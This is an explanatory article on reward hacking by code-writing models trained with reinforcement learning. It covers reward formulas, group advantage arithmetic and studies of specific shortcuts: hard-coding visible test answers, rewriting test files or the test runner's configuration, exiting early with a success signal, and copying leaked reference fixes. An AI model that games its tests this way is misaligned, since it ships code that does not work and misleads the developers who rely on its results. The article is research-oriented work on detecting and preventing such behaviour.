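# Reward hacking in code-writing models trained by reinforcement learning, and duplicate-penalty buffers as a countermeasure

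## What is reward hacking in a model trained to write code?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. It occurs when the system raises the measured reward without achieving what the designers wanted to measure. The problem is older than today's language models, but it is important for those that write code because developers often train them on an automatic score. A machine runs each program the model writes, checks the output, and rewards the model if the check succeeds. This training can teach the model to program better, but it can also teach it to satisfy the check in some other way.

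Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order, and three tests printed in the prompt decide the grade: the function must return [1, 2, 3] for [3, 1, 2], [4, 5] for [5, 4], and an empty list for an empty list. One program sorts the list by comparing and swapping numbers until they are in order. Another does no sorting and only checks whether the input is one of the three test lists, then returns the stored answer. Both programs pass every test, but the second has no answer stored for [9, 7, 8].

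### One training step

Training repeats one short cycle many times. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) updated a model 12,000 times. The model had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a model writes.

The cycle starts with a prompt, which contains the description of the sorting task and its three tests. The model then writes several programs. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt, so sampling from it repeatedly gives different programs. The programs sampled for one prompt form a group. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 8 outputs per prompt, and *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a model on mathematics problems, sampled 64. Next, software outside the model runs each program on the tests and records the results, and a formula converts them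 into a reward. Finally, an update changes the model's parameters slightly to make high-scoring programs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

The update uses the number alone. How a program earned its reward has no influence on it.

Some systems allow several attempts within one cycle. Gehring and colleagues let the model try up to three times, showing it the results of the public tests after each failure. The final program must also pass tests that the model never sees.

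### Two kinds of reward

An execution-based reward depends on whether the program runs and gives the right output. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, use a scheme that they trace to CodeRL, a system from 2022:

- −1.0 for a syntax error, meaning that the code is not valid in its language
- −0.6 for a runtime error, meaning that the program starts and then crashes
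- −0.3 for a failed test
- 1.0 for passing all tests

The gaps between the negative values are useful early in training, when most programs fail and a wrong answer is still progress over a crash. For programs that run but do not pass every test, Ma and colleagues also use a finer reward of −0.3 plus 1.3 times the share of tests passed. A sorting program that passes two of the three tests would get about 0.57. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) had used the same four values in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They also gave credit for structural resemblance to a known correct program, because they considered the signal from the compiler and tests too sparse on its own.

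A performance-based reward goes further and grows with how well a working program performs. Nichols, Polasam and colleagues (2024), in *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code*, wanted fast programs. On coding-contest problems they gave an incorrect program −1, and a correct one

reward = (median runtime ÷ the program's own runtime) − 1,

where the median comes from existing submissions to the same problem. A program that matches the median gets 0, one that runs twice as fast gets 1, and one that takes twice as long gets −0.5. Since the ratio is always positive, a correct program always scores above −1, though a very slow one only barely. There is no fixed ceiling, so the reward still separates good programs from better ones after all of them pass the tests, where a pass-or-fail score would be flat. It offers no protection against the lookup program, however. On long test lists,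 looking up an answer would probably take less time than sorting, and the dishonest program would then score higher than the honest one.

### From rewards to an update

The update needs to know whether a reward is good or bad for the prompt in question, since 0.5 may be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one. The advantage supplies this: it measures how much better an output scored than the rest of its group, and it sets how strongly training reinforces that output. Earlier recipes usually trained a second model to estimate the score one should expect. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the second model and takes the expectation from the group itself:

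advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

Take a group of four sorting programs under the −1.0 to 1.0 scheme. The mean reward is 0.175 and the standard deviation about 0.86.

| Program | Result | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares and swaps until sorted | Passes all tests | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Looks up the three answers | Passes all tests | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| Sorts in descending order | Fails a test | −0.3 | −0.55 |
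| Lacks a closing bracket | Syntax error | −1.0 | −1.36 |

The honest program and the lookup program have the same advantage, so the update reinforces them equally. If all four programs had scored the same, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group, as *DAPO* (2025), a later variant of GRPO, points out.

Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the starting model and so discourages it from losing what it had already learned. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *DAPO* dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, and Ma and colleagues report that other recipes have gradually done the same. In their experiments, runs with the penalty stopped improving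 early, while runs with no constraint improved for a time and then collapsed.

### The reward that is measured and the goal that is meant

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea of a gamed objective, in its present form, to the AI safety literature in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described objective functions with an easy solution that satisfies the function literally but defeats the designer's purpose. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess, so it closes its eyes. One of the causes they listed was Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. For example, the robot's success may well track how much bleach it uses under ordinary conditions, but if it is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

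A similar gap exists in code. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey of more than 50 papers, that people want software to be correct, secure, efficient and readable, and that these goals compete and do not reduce well to one number. A handful of tests cannot establish even that the code is correct.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. It uses two functions. The proxy reward is what training measures, and the true reward is what the designers want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks one higher and the true reward ranks the other higher. In symbols, with J for the average reward that a policy earns, there exist policies π and π′ for which

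J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The sorting task meets this condition. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 for passing the three tests and 0 otherwise, and the true reward is 1 for a function that sorts any list and 0 otherwise. A policy that always writes the lookup program earns 1 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. A policy that writes a correct sort nine times out of ten, and a program that crashes the rest of the time, earns 0.9 on average on both. The proxy therefore ranks the lookup policy higher, even though that policy never writes a working sort.

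Skalse and colleagues proved that, if every probabilistic policy is allowed, a proxy reward is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two functions gives every policy the same score. Unhackable here means that no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The theorem applies to language models because they are probabilistic policies, but it doesn't show that a given training run will find a bad policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, and they also showed that useful unhackable proxies exist for finite sets of policies.

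Hackability in this sense is a property of two reward functions. To count hacks in experiments, Khalifa and colleagues apply the same two functions to single outputs. They call an output a hack if its measured reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. They built a task in which both rewards are easy to compute. The model must combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target, but it can also edit the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. In one case, a model could not make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It changed the target to 175, which it could reach, and passed.

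*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. Optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking when the resulting policy earns less true reward than the base policy. By that definition, a code model that looks up answers on a few problems and genuinely improves on the rest would not be reward hacking, whereas judging each output separately would count every lookup. Researchers mostly judge code models by single outputs, and the boundaries below concern those.

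### Bugs, bad tests and overfitting

An ordinary bug can produce the same two scores as a hack. For example, a program might walk through the list once and swap neighbours that are out of order. One pass is enough to sort [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4], so the program passes all three tests, but it turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3]. Its measured reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Unlike the lookup program, its code is a mistaken attempt at sorting and doesn't refer to the tests.

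In the arithmetic task of Khalifa and colleagues, a hack cannot be confused with a bug, because passing without a solution requires editing a file. On ordinary programming problems it can, since a program with either fault may pass the visible tests and fail held-out ones, whose results never affect the reward. For these problems, a language model reads each program and flags it as a hack only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed values designed to pass them. One flagged program returns 6 for [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9] and 0 for everything else, which reproduces its two visible tests. Khalifa and colleagues class another program as merely buggy because it sorts a list and limits the gaps between neighbours, as the problem requires, but omits a condition on the first element. The flags agreed moderately to substantially with human labels (Cohen's kappa, which corrects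 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81), so a fair number of individual verdicts remain open to dispute.

A wrong test causes the opposite error. If the second sorting test mistakenly required [5, 4] to stay as it is, a program that sorts correctly would fail, and training would discourage it. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) calls this a false negative reward, and uses "false positive reward" for the case where incorrect code passes weak tests. It reports that either kind can make training settle early on a poor policy or collapse. Telling a bad test from a bad program takes work. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), some machine-generated tests rejected verified programs because the test inputs were outside the specification, while others exposed real bugs in programs labeled "correct".

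Flawed tests may well make reward hacking more likely. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents 154 programming problems and found nine whose tests either broke the problem's own rules or accepted only one of several valid answers. OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded test answers on four of those nine, and on one of the other 145. Nine problems is a small sample, but the difference is large, and on some of the nine a legitimate solution had practically no chance of passing.

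Ordinary overfitting is harder to separate from reward hacking. Overfitting means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. A model trained against weak tests may learn to neglect corner cases, or to write slow brute-force code, because neither lowers its reward. This can happen even if none of its programs mentions a test. *AceReason-Nemotron* suggests that such learning may explain the damage from false positives.

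Some programs are hard to classify because they contain no test answers, but their limits closely match what the tests cover. For example, a function that sorts lists of up to three numbers and returns longer lists unchanged could be an incomplete attempt or a way around the task. Gabor and colleagues put such programs in a separate category, "heuristic solutions", which they regard as undesirable but not as blatant reward hacking. They concede that some might pass for a best effort. The coding rubric in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes hard-coding and any other way of passing the tests without solving the task.

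The choice of definition strongly affects the hack rate, the share of outputs or tasks in which a model reward hacks. On the 145 sound problems of *EvilGenie*, Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, hard-coded answers in 2.1% of cases and wrote heuristic solutions in another 20.7%. Its hack rate is therefore about 2% if only hard-coding counts, or about 23% if heuristic solutions count too. Definitions also differ on whether a hack must succeed. Gabor and colleagues include hard-coding attempts that fail even the visible tests, but Khalifa and colleagues would exclude them because they earn no reward.

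None of these definitions depends on what the model intended. Amodei and colleagues noted that, from the agent's side, a flaw in the reward is just part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is a strategy like any other. Khalifa and colleagues write that "No hidden agenda is required". They contrast reward hacking with scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims against its designers' wishes, and with sandbagging, in which it underperforms on purpose. Both presuppose some strategic deception. One of their trained models, asked for the largest proper divisor of a number, wrote a function that always returns 1. A comment above the function explained that the model was overriding the implementation to make the test pass, but the function would be a hack even without the comment.

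## Why does training strengthen a shortcut once the model finds one?

In the group of four sorting programs above, the lookup program and the honest sort both had an advantage of 0.96. The lookup program's advantage would have been larger without the honest sort. A hack gets the largest advantage when every other program in its group fails, which happens often when the tasks are too hard for the model.

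### The arithmetic of a lone success

Suppose that one of G outputs scores a and the others all score b, with a above b. Call the gap d = a − b. The group mean is b + d/G, so the high scorer is d(G − 1)/G above the mean and each of the others is d/G below it. The variance is the average of the squared distances:

variance = [(d(G − 1)/G)² + (G − 1)(d/G)²] ÷ G = d²(G − 1)/G².

The standard deviation is the square root of this, d√(G − 1)/G. Dividing each distance by it gives

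advantage of the high scorer = √(G − 1), and advantage of each other output = −1/√(G − 1).

The gap d cancels out, so in a group of 16 the high scorer gets 3.87 and every other output gets −0.26, whether the gap is 1 or 0.01. Without the division by the standard deviation, the high scorer would get 0.94 for a gap of 1 and only 0.009 for a gap of 0.01. A penalty that leaves a lone hack slightly above a group of failures therefore doesn't weaken the push toward the hack.

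Honest solutions in the same group weaken the reinforcement of a hack. The table shows a group of 16 programs that includes one hack. The honest programs get the same score as the hack, and the failures all get the same lower score.

| Honest solutions | Failures | Advantage of the hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
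| 14 | 1 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | none |

Each legitimate program has the same advantage as the hack, but there are more legitimate programs, so they get most of the reinforcement.

How fast a hack spreads also depends on how often it occurs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to describe this. Under GRPO, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to its prevalence (the fraction of outputs that show it) times its mean advantage. Suppose groups contain 16 outputs and every output without the hack fails. A hack that appears once in 1,000 outputs will nearly always be alone in its group, so its advantage is about 3.87 and the product is about 0.004. When half of all outputs are hacks, each has an advantage of only about 1, but the product is about 0.5. Growth should therefore be almost unnoticeable at first and then accelerate.

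A related equation in the report predicts that the average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation of rewards within a group. The equation's constant was fitted on one run, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains in each part of the reward across 318 runs. This is evidence about rewards in general rather than hacks specifically, though the report also accurately predicted how changes to the reward function would suppress misbehaviour.

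### Copied reference code in the Kevin study

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, blame advantage normalisation for the reward hacking they saw while training models to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Each task came with a reference implementation in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. The model had to write a faster equivalent in CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its processors. There were 180 training tasks, and the basic set-up sampled 16 outputs for each. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

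0.3 + (reference runtime ÷ kernel runtime).

The reference is in the prompt and is correct by definition, so a program that calls it should be correct, run at the reference's speed, and score about 1.3. A genuine kernel that is correct but half as fast as the reference scores 0.8. In a group with one of each and 14 failures, the program that calls the reference would have an advantage of 3.26 and the genuine kernel 1.87.

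The early experiments used smaller models, such as a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and these hacked frequently. Some outputs copied the reference implementation. Others wrapped it in a try-except block, which lets a Python program continue after an error, or defined a class that inherited the reference's method. In every case, PyTorch did the work meant for the new kernel. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to learn the task.

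Baronio and colleagues reason that when a model cannot write a correct kernel, hacked kernels are probably the only outputs with a positive reward, and normalisation reinforces them disproportionately. This matches the earlier example of a lone success, which has an advantage of 3.87. Their explanation is consistent with that arithmetic, but they did not test it by training without normalisation, and they report no hack rates.

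Baronio and colleagues responded by using a stronger base model, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B, which could solve enough tasks honestly for honest solutions to compete with the hacks. It still found a subtler shortcut on one set of tasks, which asked for several operations fused into a single kernel. Fusing operations saves time because intermediate results do not have to go back to memory. The model fused only the trivial operations, such as taking a maximum, and left the expensive ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. The researchers then made the format check stricter, so that any response containing PyTorch's functional operators scored 0.

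The final model, which could also revise its kernels after seeing the results, solved 82% of 100 new tasks, compared with 56% for the base model. The kernels' mean speed rose from 0.53 to 1.10 times that of the reference. The evaluation included the format and hacking checks, so the known shortcuts cannot account for these gains.

Baronio and colleagues tried giving partial credit to kernels that merely compiled or ran, and the model learned to write kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct. The derivation suggests this happened because, when no kernel in a group works and only one compiles, that kernel gets the same advantage as a lone correct kernel would, however small the credit for compiling.

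### Where the first hack comes from

Training can only reinforce behavior that the model produces. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a toy policy, a table of prompts and possible actions trained by GRPO. If no action in the table shows a trait, the trait cannot become more common, even if it would correlate with high reward.

Rare behaviour is likely to appear in a large training run. If a model hacks once in 1,000 outputs, a group of 16 outputs has about a 1.6% chance of containing a hack. A training step with 16 such groups has about a 23% chance, and 100 steps would produce about 26 hacks even if the rate never rose.

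A behaviour can still be too rare for the model to learn, as *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found for a useful one. The model had to decide when to give up on a key that kept failing and switch to a hammer. When the switch made up 1 in 23 decisions in the earlier training data, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it was rarer, reinforcement learning tended to strengthen the model's existing preference instead.

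Difficult tasks favor a hack because they leave few or no honest solutions for training to reward instead. They may also make a model more likely to try cheating. OpenAI's o4-mini, which Khalifa and colleagues used to generate training examples, occasionally cheated on their arithmetic task when it could not find a correct solution.

An impossible task is the extreme case, because no honest output can succeed and every positive advantage goes to a hack. The faulty problems in *EvilGenie* came close to this, and Codex hard-coded answers there far more often than elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* raises the broader worry that many automatically graded training tasks are malformed or impossible and mainly train models to cheat. It reports an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst environments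 they could find. The resulting model, which they named "Hacker Opus", cheated and gamed benchmarks in dozens of recorded examples.

If a task is leaky, meaning it exposes its tests or lets the model replace them, training can strengthen a shortcut even when the task is not difficult, because the hack may be easier to write than the solution.

### Hacks in earlier training data

A model can also learn the hack before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples, commonly written by a stronger model. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether a few dishonest examples at this stage affect what happens later. They used the two-file arithmetic task described above, where the model can solve the problem, change it, or change the test.

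Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from o4-mini and kept those that passed the test, which is common practice. Of the 15,599 that remained, fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) were hacks. The filter could not remove them because a successful hack passes the test by definition. They fine-tuned models on these examples, then trained them with GRPO on 4,000 new problems. The reward depended on passing the test and on correct formatting. They also recorded whether the arithmetic was right, but this had no effect on the reward.

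Without the fine-tuning stage, two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six improved at the task, although the loophole was open to them too. With fine-tuning, several of those six also learned to hack. Their hack rates started near zero and began to climb within 100 training steps. The rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90% during training and exceeded 96% in the final evaluation.

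Hacking stayed near zero in Llama3.1-8B and below 20% in Llama3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the smaller models had just seen too few hacks by fine-tuning three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks.

| Model | Final hack rate with 5% hacks | With 10% or 20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
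| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |

In all three models, more contamination led to earlier hacking, and hacking rose most slowly when hacks made up 5% of the set. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks matters, rather than the number. But the experiment can't separate the two effects, because the set size was fixed at 2,000 and the number of hacks therefore rose with the proportion, from 100 to 200 to 400.

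When Khalifa and colleagues deleted every hack from the fine-tuning data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero. This is the best evidence that the examples were responsible. The model solved about 78% of the problems correctly, more than under any other countermeasure they tried.

The kind of hack a model uses also seems to come from its training data. After imitating o4-mini, which sometimes changed the verification code, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test file in nearly all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no such examples, changed the target number instead. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two models also differ in size.

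The 7-billion-parameter model hacked 96.3% of the time when it always chose its most probable next word, and 85.0% when it sampled more freely. The smaller model stayed near 60% in both cases. Khalifa and colleagues interpret the difference as a kind of mode collapse, in which a model's outputs narrow to a few repeated solutions.

Several models also got worse at the arithmetic as hacking spread, and some abandoned correct solutions they had been able to find. Models have an incentive to rewrite the test because doing so earns full reward on every problem, including those where their arithmetic would be wrong.

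### Predicting when hacking will take over

If a shortcut's growth depends on its prevalence and advantage, it should be predictable. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried to predict the onset of reward hacking, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs are hacks. They recorded 325 training runs of two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on LeetCode programming problems.

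Most runs used an environment with a serious leak. The prompt named a function, run_tests(), that would evaluate the program but did not show its code, so the model could write its own version. An output earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the real tests or the model's own. Deng and colleagues counted an output as a hack if its test function was too lenient, even when the program itself was correct.

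The initial hack rate was not enough to predict when a model would reach onset. A model that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. The learning rate and the order of the problems also mattered. Chance played a part too, since repeated runs of the same recipe reached onset at different times.

SimHack is a small simulator of this process. For each problem it stores the probabilities that an output will be correct, a hack, or something else. At each simulated step it does the following:

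1. It selects problems in the order that the planned run would use, and draws a group of outputs for each from the stored probabilities.
2. It normalises the rewards within each group, as GRPO does.
3. It adjusts the probabilities for all problems, including those not in the current batch.

The third step requires knowing how strongly a success on one problem affects behaviour on another. SimHack estimates this from a few real runs. In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the results of eight training recipes for the 4-billion-parameter model. They had also run each of those recipes ten times.

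SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of a recipe to predict the other five gave a larger error, 23.5%, because repeated runs vary so much. The simulator also ranked the recipes fairly well by risk, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Both methods had zero error on one recipe, probably because its runs never reached onset and so all counted as ending at the last step. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is about 12.9%.

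The runs also showed that larger groups can make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that sampling more outputs per problem makes the model more likely to discover a rare hack. The derivation above gives another reason, since the advantage of a lone hack rises from 3.87 in a group of 16 to 7.94 in a group of 64.

Training on problems in order from easy to hard, a common practice, also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. This order groups the hard problems at the end, where the model finds few honest solutions that training could reinforce instead of hacks.

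Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four hand-designed problem orders. In real training, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Before onset, the share of programs that were correct without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The chosen orders delay hacking but leave the loophole open. The method also needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems, with hacks already labelled by a detector, so it cannot warn of an exploit that nobody has seen.

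### Strategies that work on many tasks

Reward alone does not easily explain one of Deng and colleagues' results. In a second environment, the prompt showed example tests and asked for the most minimal code, and any program that passed the examples earned full reward. Among programs that passed only the examples, mistaken algorithms were fairly common at first and clear hard-coding was much rarer. Hard-coding later came to dominate, even though both earned the same reward.

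A likely explanation is that hard-coding transfers between problems. Copying answers from the prompt works on any problem that prints them, while a particular mistaken algorithm fits only one. The simulator's estimates are consistent with this. In those estimates, a grid-colouring problem had the strongest effect on hacking on other problems, and one recorded program for it stored the answers for three grid sizes and returned 0 for all others.

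Transfer also occurred in the key-and-hammer experiment. In one run, the model never tried the hammer under a certain rule during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. A behaviour must appear on some task before training can reinforce it, but it can then become common on tasks where the model did not try it during training.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research present a general theory of such changes. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They verified it in experiments with different training pipelines and models.

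The variety of the training may matter. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay with a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Redwood Research, a safety organisation, defines a reward-seeking motivation narrowly, as a pattern that favours whichever actions the model expects to earn high reward. The model need not have a coherent long-term goal. A coding model with this motivation would look for what the grader checks, whatever the task.

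Training in more environments could favor strategies that work everywhere over tricks that work in only one environment. Suppose a training run has 10,000 updates, split evenly among its environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one has 1,000 chances to be reinforced. With 1,000 environments, it has 10. A strategy that works in all of them has 10,000 chances in both cases.

In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out less probable and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability and diversity, so a given percentage fall in starting probability requires a roughly fixed percentage rise in diversity.

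The count above assumes that an update in one environment makes the general strategy more probable in the others, while skills specific to one environment do not spread. It also assumes that the general strategy appears at least occasionally at the start and earns about as much as its rivals. The assumption about transfer matters most, because without transfer the strategy would have to grow separately in each environment and would lose its advantage. According to one comment on *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking is the easier path if it transfers more readily than the local skills can be learned.

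Another commenter points out that arithmetic probably generalises well too and is not reward-seeking. The same is true of reading a specification carefully or checking one's own code. If the tasks are sound and within the model's ability, these skills also earn reward across environments, so more varied training should strengthen them too.

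## What shortcuts do code-writing models take?

Models have found shortcuts at every step that produces the reward: running the program, testing its output, measuring its speed, and turning the results into a number. They have also used leftover files that contain the answer.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) cites an earlier scheme with six categories: specification gaming, reward tampering, misalignment, proxy optimisation, exploitation patterns and wireheading. The categories overlap, since a program that stores test answers could fit at least three of them. Sorting shortcuts by what they exploit is more useful for choosing a countermeasure. For example, locking the test files does not stop a program that stores the answers.

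In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team measured how often a coding agent took several shortcuts on training tasks from public software projects. A coding agent is a model that runs commands and edits files over many steps. An automated review searched the record of each attempt for suspicious behaviour. About 60% of attempts passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
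|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Retrieving leftover copies of the solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Looking up the fix elsewhere | 7.03% | 61.69% |

These are rates of suspicious behaviour, not confirmed hacks. The low pass rates in the first four rows also don't prove that those shortcuts are useless. The Qwen Team attributes the low pass rates to its earlier clean-up of the environment, which had removed later versions of each project from its history. But agents may also tamper mostly when stuck on a hard task, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

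### Interfering with the check

The most direct shortcut is to disable or weaken the tests. A program can report success and exit before the tests run, or the model can change the test files. In the sorting example, a model with access to the tests could replace the expected answers with whatever its function returns.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes two shortcuts on hard programming-contest problems. Some submissions ended early with the signal for a successful run, and others altered a configuration file of the test software. The researchers read 200 submissions of each kind that their automatic rule had labelled as hacks, and all 400 were hacks. Probably fewer than 1% of the submissions the rule labels are false alarms, but this check can't detect hacks that the rule missed.

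A model that learns to interfere with its task may use one method almost exclusively. In Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic task, one model rewrote the test file and another changed the target number, each in more than 99.9% of its hacks.

Studies disagree about whether interference counts when the program is also correct. Khalifa and colleagues' definition excludes such cases, but *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to the test files, because the rules given to its agents forbid editing them. The agents may read the files freely.

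### Special-casing the visible tests

The lookup program in the sorting example stores the tests' answers without changing the tests. An agent can do the same on a larger scale by opening the file of test cases and writing code that returns the listed outputs. The agent needs only read access to the test file, which may help explain why overfitting to visible tests is the most common behaviour in the Qwen Team's figures.

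Special-casing also occurs in milder forms. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied it in *COBALT* by giving models wrong tests. COBALT trains models to revise a program after it fails a test. It collects sequences of attempts once, in advance, and then trains the model to write only the next revision, which takes less compute than generating whole sequences throughout training. COBALT raised the share of problems that Qwen3 8B solved on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, from 32.3% to 38.5%.

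For the experiment with wrong tests, Chen and colleagues took 184 problems and swapped the expected outputs of two visible tests in each. No correct program could pass those two tests. The model wrote a program, saw one failing test, revised the program, and repeated this up to eight times. A revision counted as a hack if it passed a wrong test that the previous version had failed, and also passed all the correct visible tests. GPT-5 sorted the hacks into three main groups, and its labels matched the researchers' own on 47 of 50 examples:

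- **Hard-coding** adds a special case for the test. One program for recognising prime numbers gained a line that returned "true" for 0, because a wrong test required it.
- **Logic overfitting** changes the algorithm in a way that looks general but exists only to fit the wrong test.
- **Semantic drift** replaces the problem with a different one in which the wrong test would be right.

The table gives the number of hacks by Qwen3 8B before training, after COBALT, and after a version of COBALT whose training data included wrong tests.

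| | Before training | After COBALT | After COBALT with wrong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding | 73 | 435 | 15 |
| Logic overfitting | 67 | 171 | 6 |
| Semantic drift | 89 | 249 | 64 |
| Total | 229 | 855 | 85 |

With 16 attempts per problem and eight revisions per attempt, hacks rose from about 1% of revisions to 3.6%. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, since a revision must pass all the correct visible tests to count as a hack. Skill alone wouldn't explain why hard-coding grew from 32% of the hacks to 51%.

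COBALT's reward depended on hidden tests, so hard-coding the answers to visible ones would have earned little reward during training. Chen and colleagues think the models instead learned to rely too heavily on test feedback, a habit that helps when the tests are correct. Including incorrect tests in training nearly eliminated hard-coding but slightly lowered the score on LiveCodeBench (37.4%, against 38.0% for otherwise identical training).

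Semantic drift is the most debatable of the three groups, because when a test contradicts a model's interpretation of the problem, revising that interpretation may be reasonable. It was the most common form in most of the models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Drift is harder to spot than hard-coding because the program looks like an ordinary solution to a different problem.

### Finding the answer instead of deriving it

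Developers build many training tasks by restoring a project to its state before a bug was fixed and asking the model to fix the bug. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that they usually copy the whole project and then return it to the earlier version, so the real fix may still be in the copy.

*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a model used an existing solution it found during training. The models had 27 billion parameters and were trained on a mixture of code repair, terminal tasks, office work, and adding features to software. On a task from Django, a web framework, the model found the fix in the project's history and applied it. On a feature-writing task in the paper's own CodeWorld environment, it copied the missing code from a leftover build folder. On a similar task in the FeatureBench benchmark, it copied the code from a parallel source folder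 and then fixed the errors this caused.

In one early training run, the model recovered reference code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward, so an attempt with recovered code was about 5.3 times as likely to earn a reward as one without it. The tasks were hard enough that another model, in initial screening, failed all eight tries on nearly 83% of the eligible feature-writing tasks. Honest solutions were therefore often rare, which is when training reinforces a shortcut like copying most strongly.

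Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified: the revealing history, build leftovers, installed copies of the project and parallel folders. They also protected the test files. However, it is hard to find every leak. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a Xiaomi model, describes leaked solutions as a recurring failure in code-repair training. The model's developers had an agent search their environments for exploits, and it found many that they had not seen during training or covered in their clean-up.

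The Qwen Team's figures suggest that the reward depends on what the search finds. Many attempts searched the history, which no longer contained the fix, and these passed slightly less often than average. Few attempts retrieved leftover copies of the solution, but 72% of those passed.

Unlike a stored test answer, recovered code usually works, so a hidden test can't expose it. Under Khalifa and colleagues' definition, using it would not be a hack if the true reward measured only whether the program is correct. But using it defeats the purpose of the task, which was to train or measure the ability to write the fix. Detecting it requires a record of how the model arrived at the code.

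### Deceiving a performance measurement

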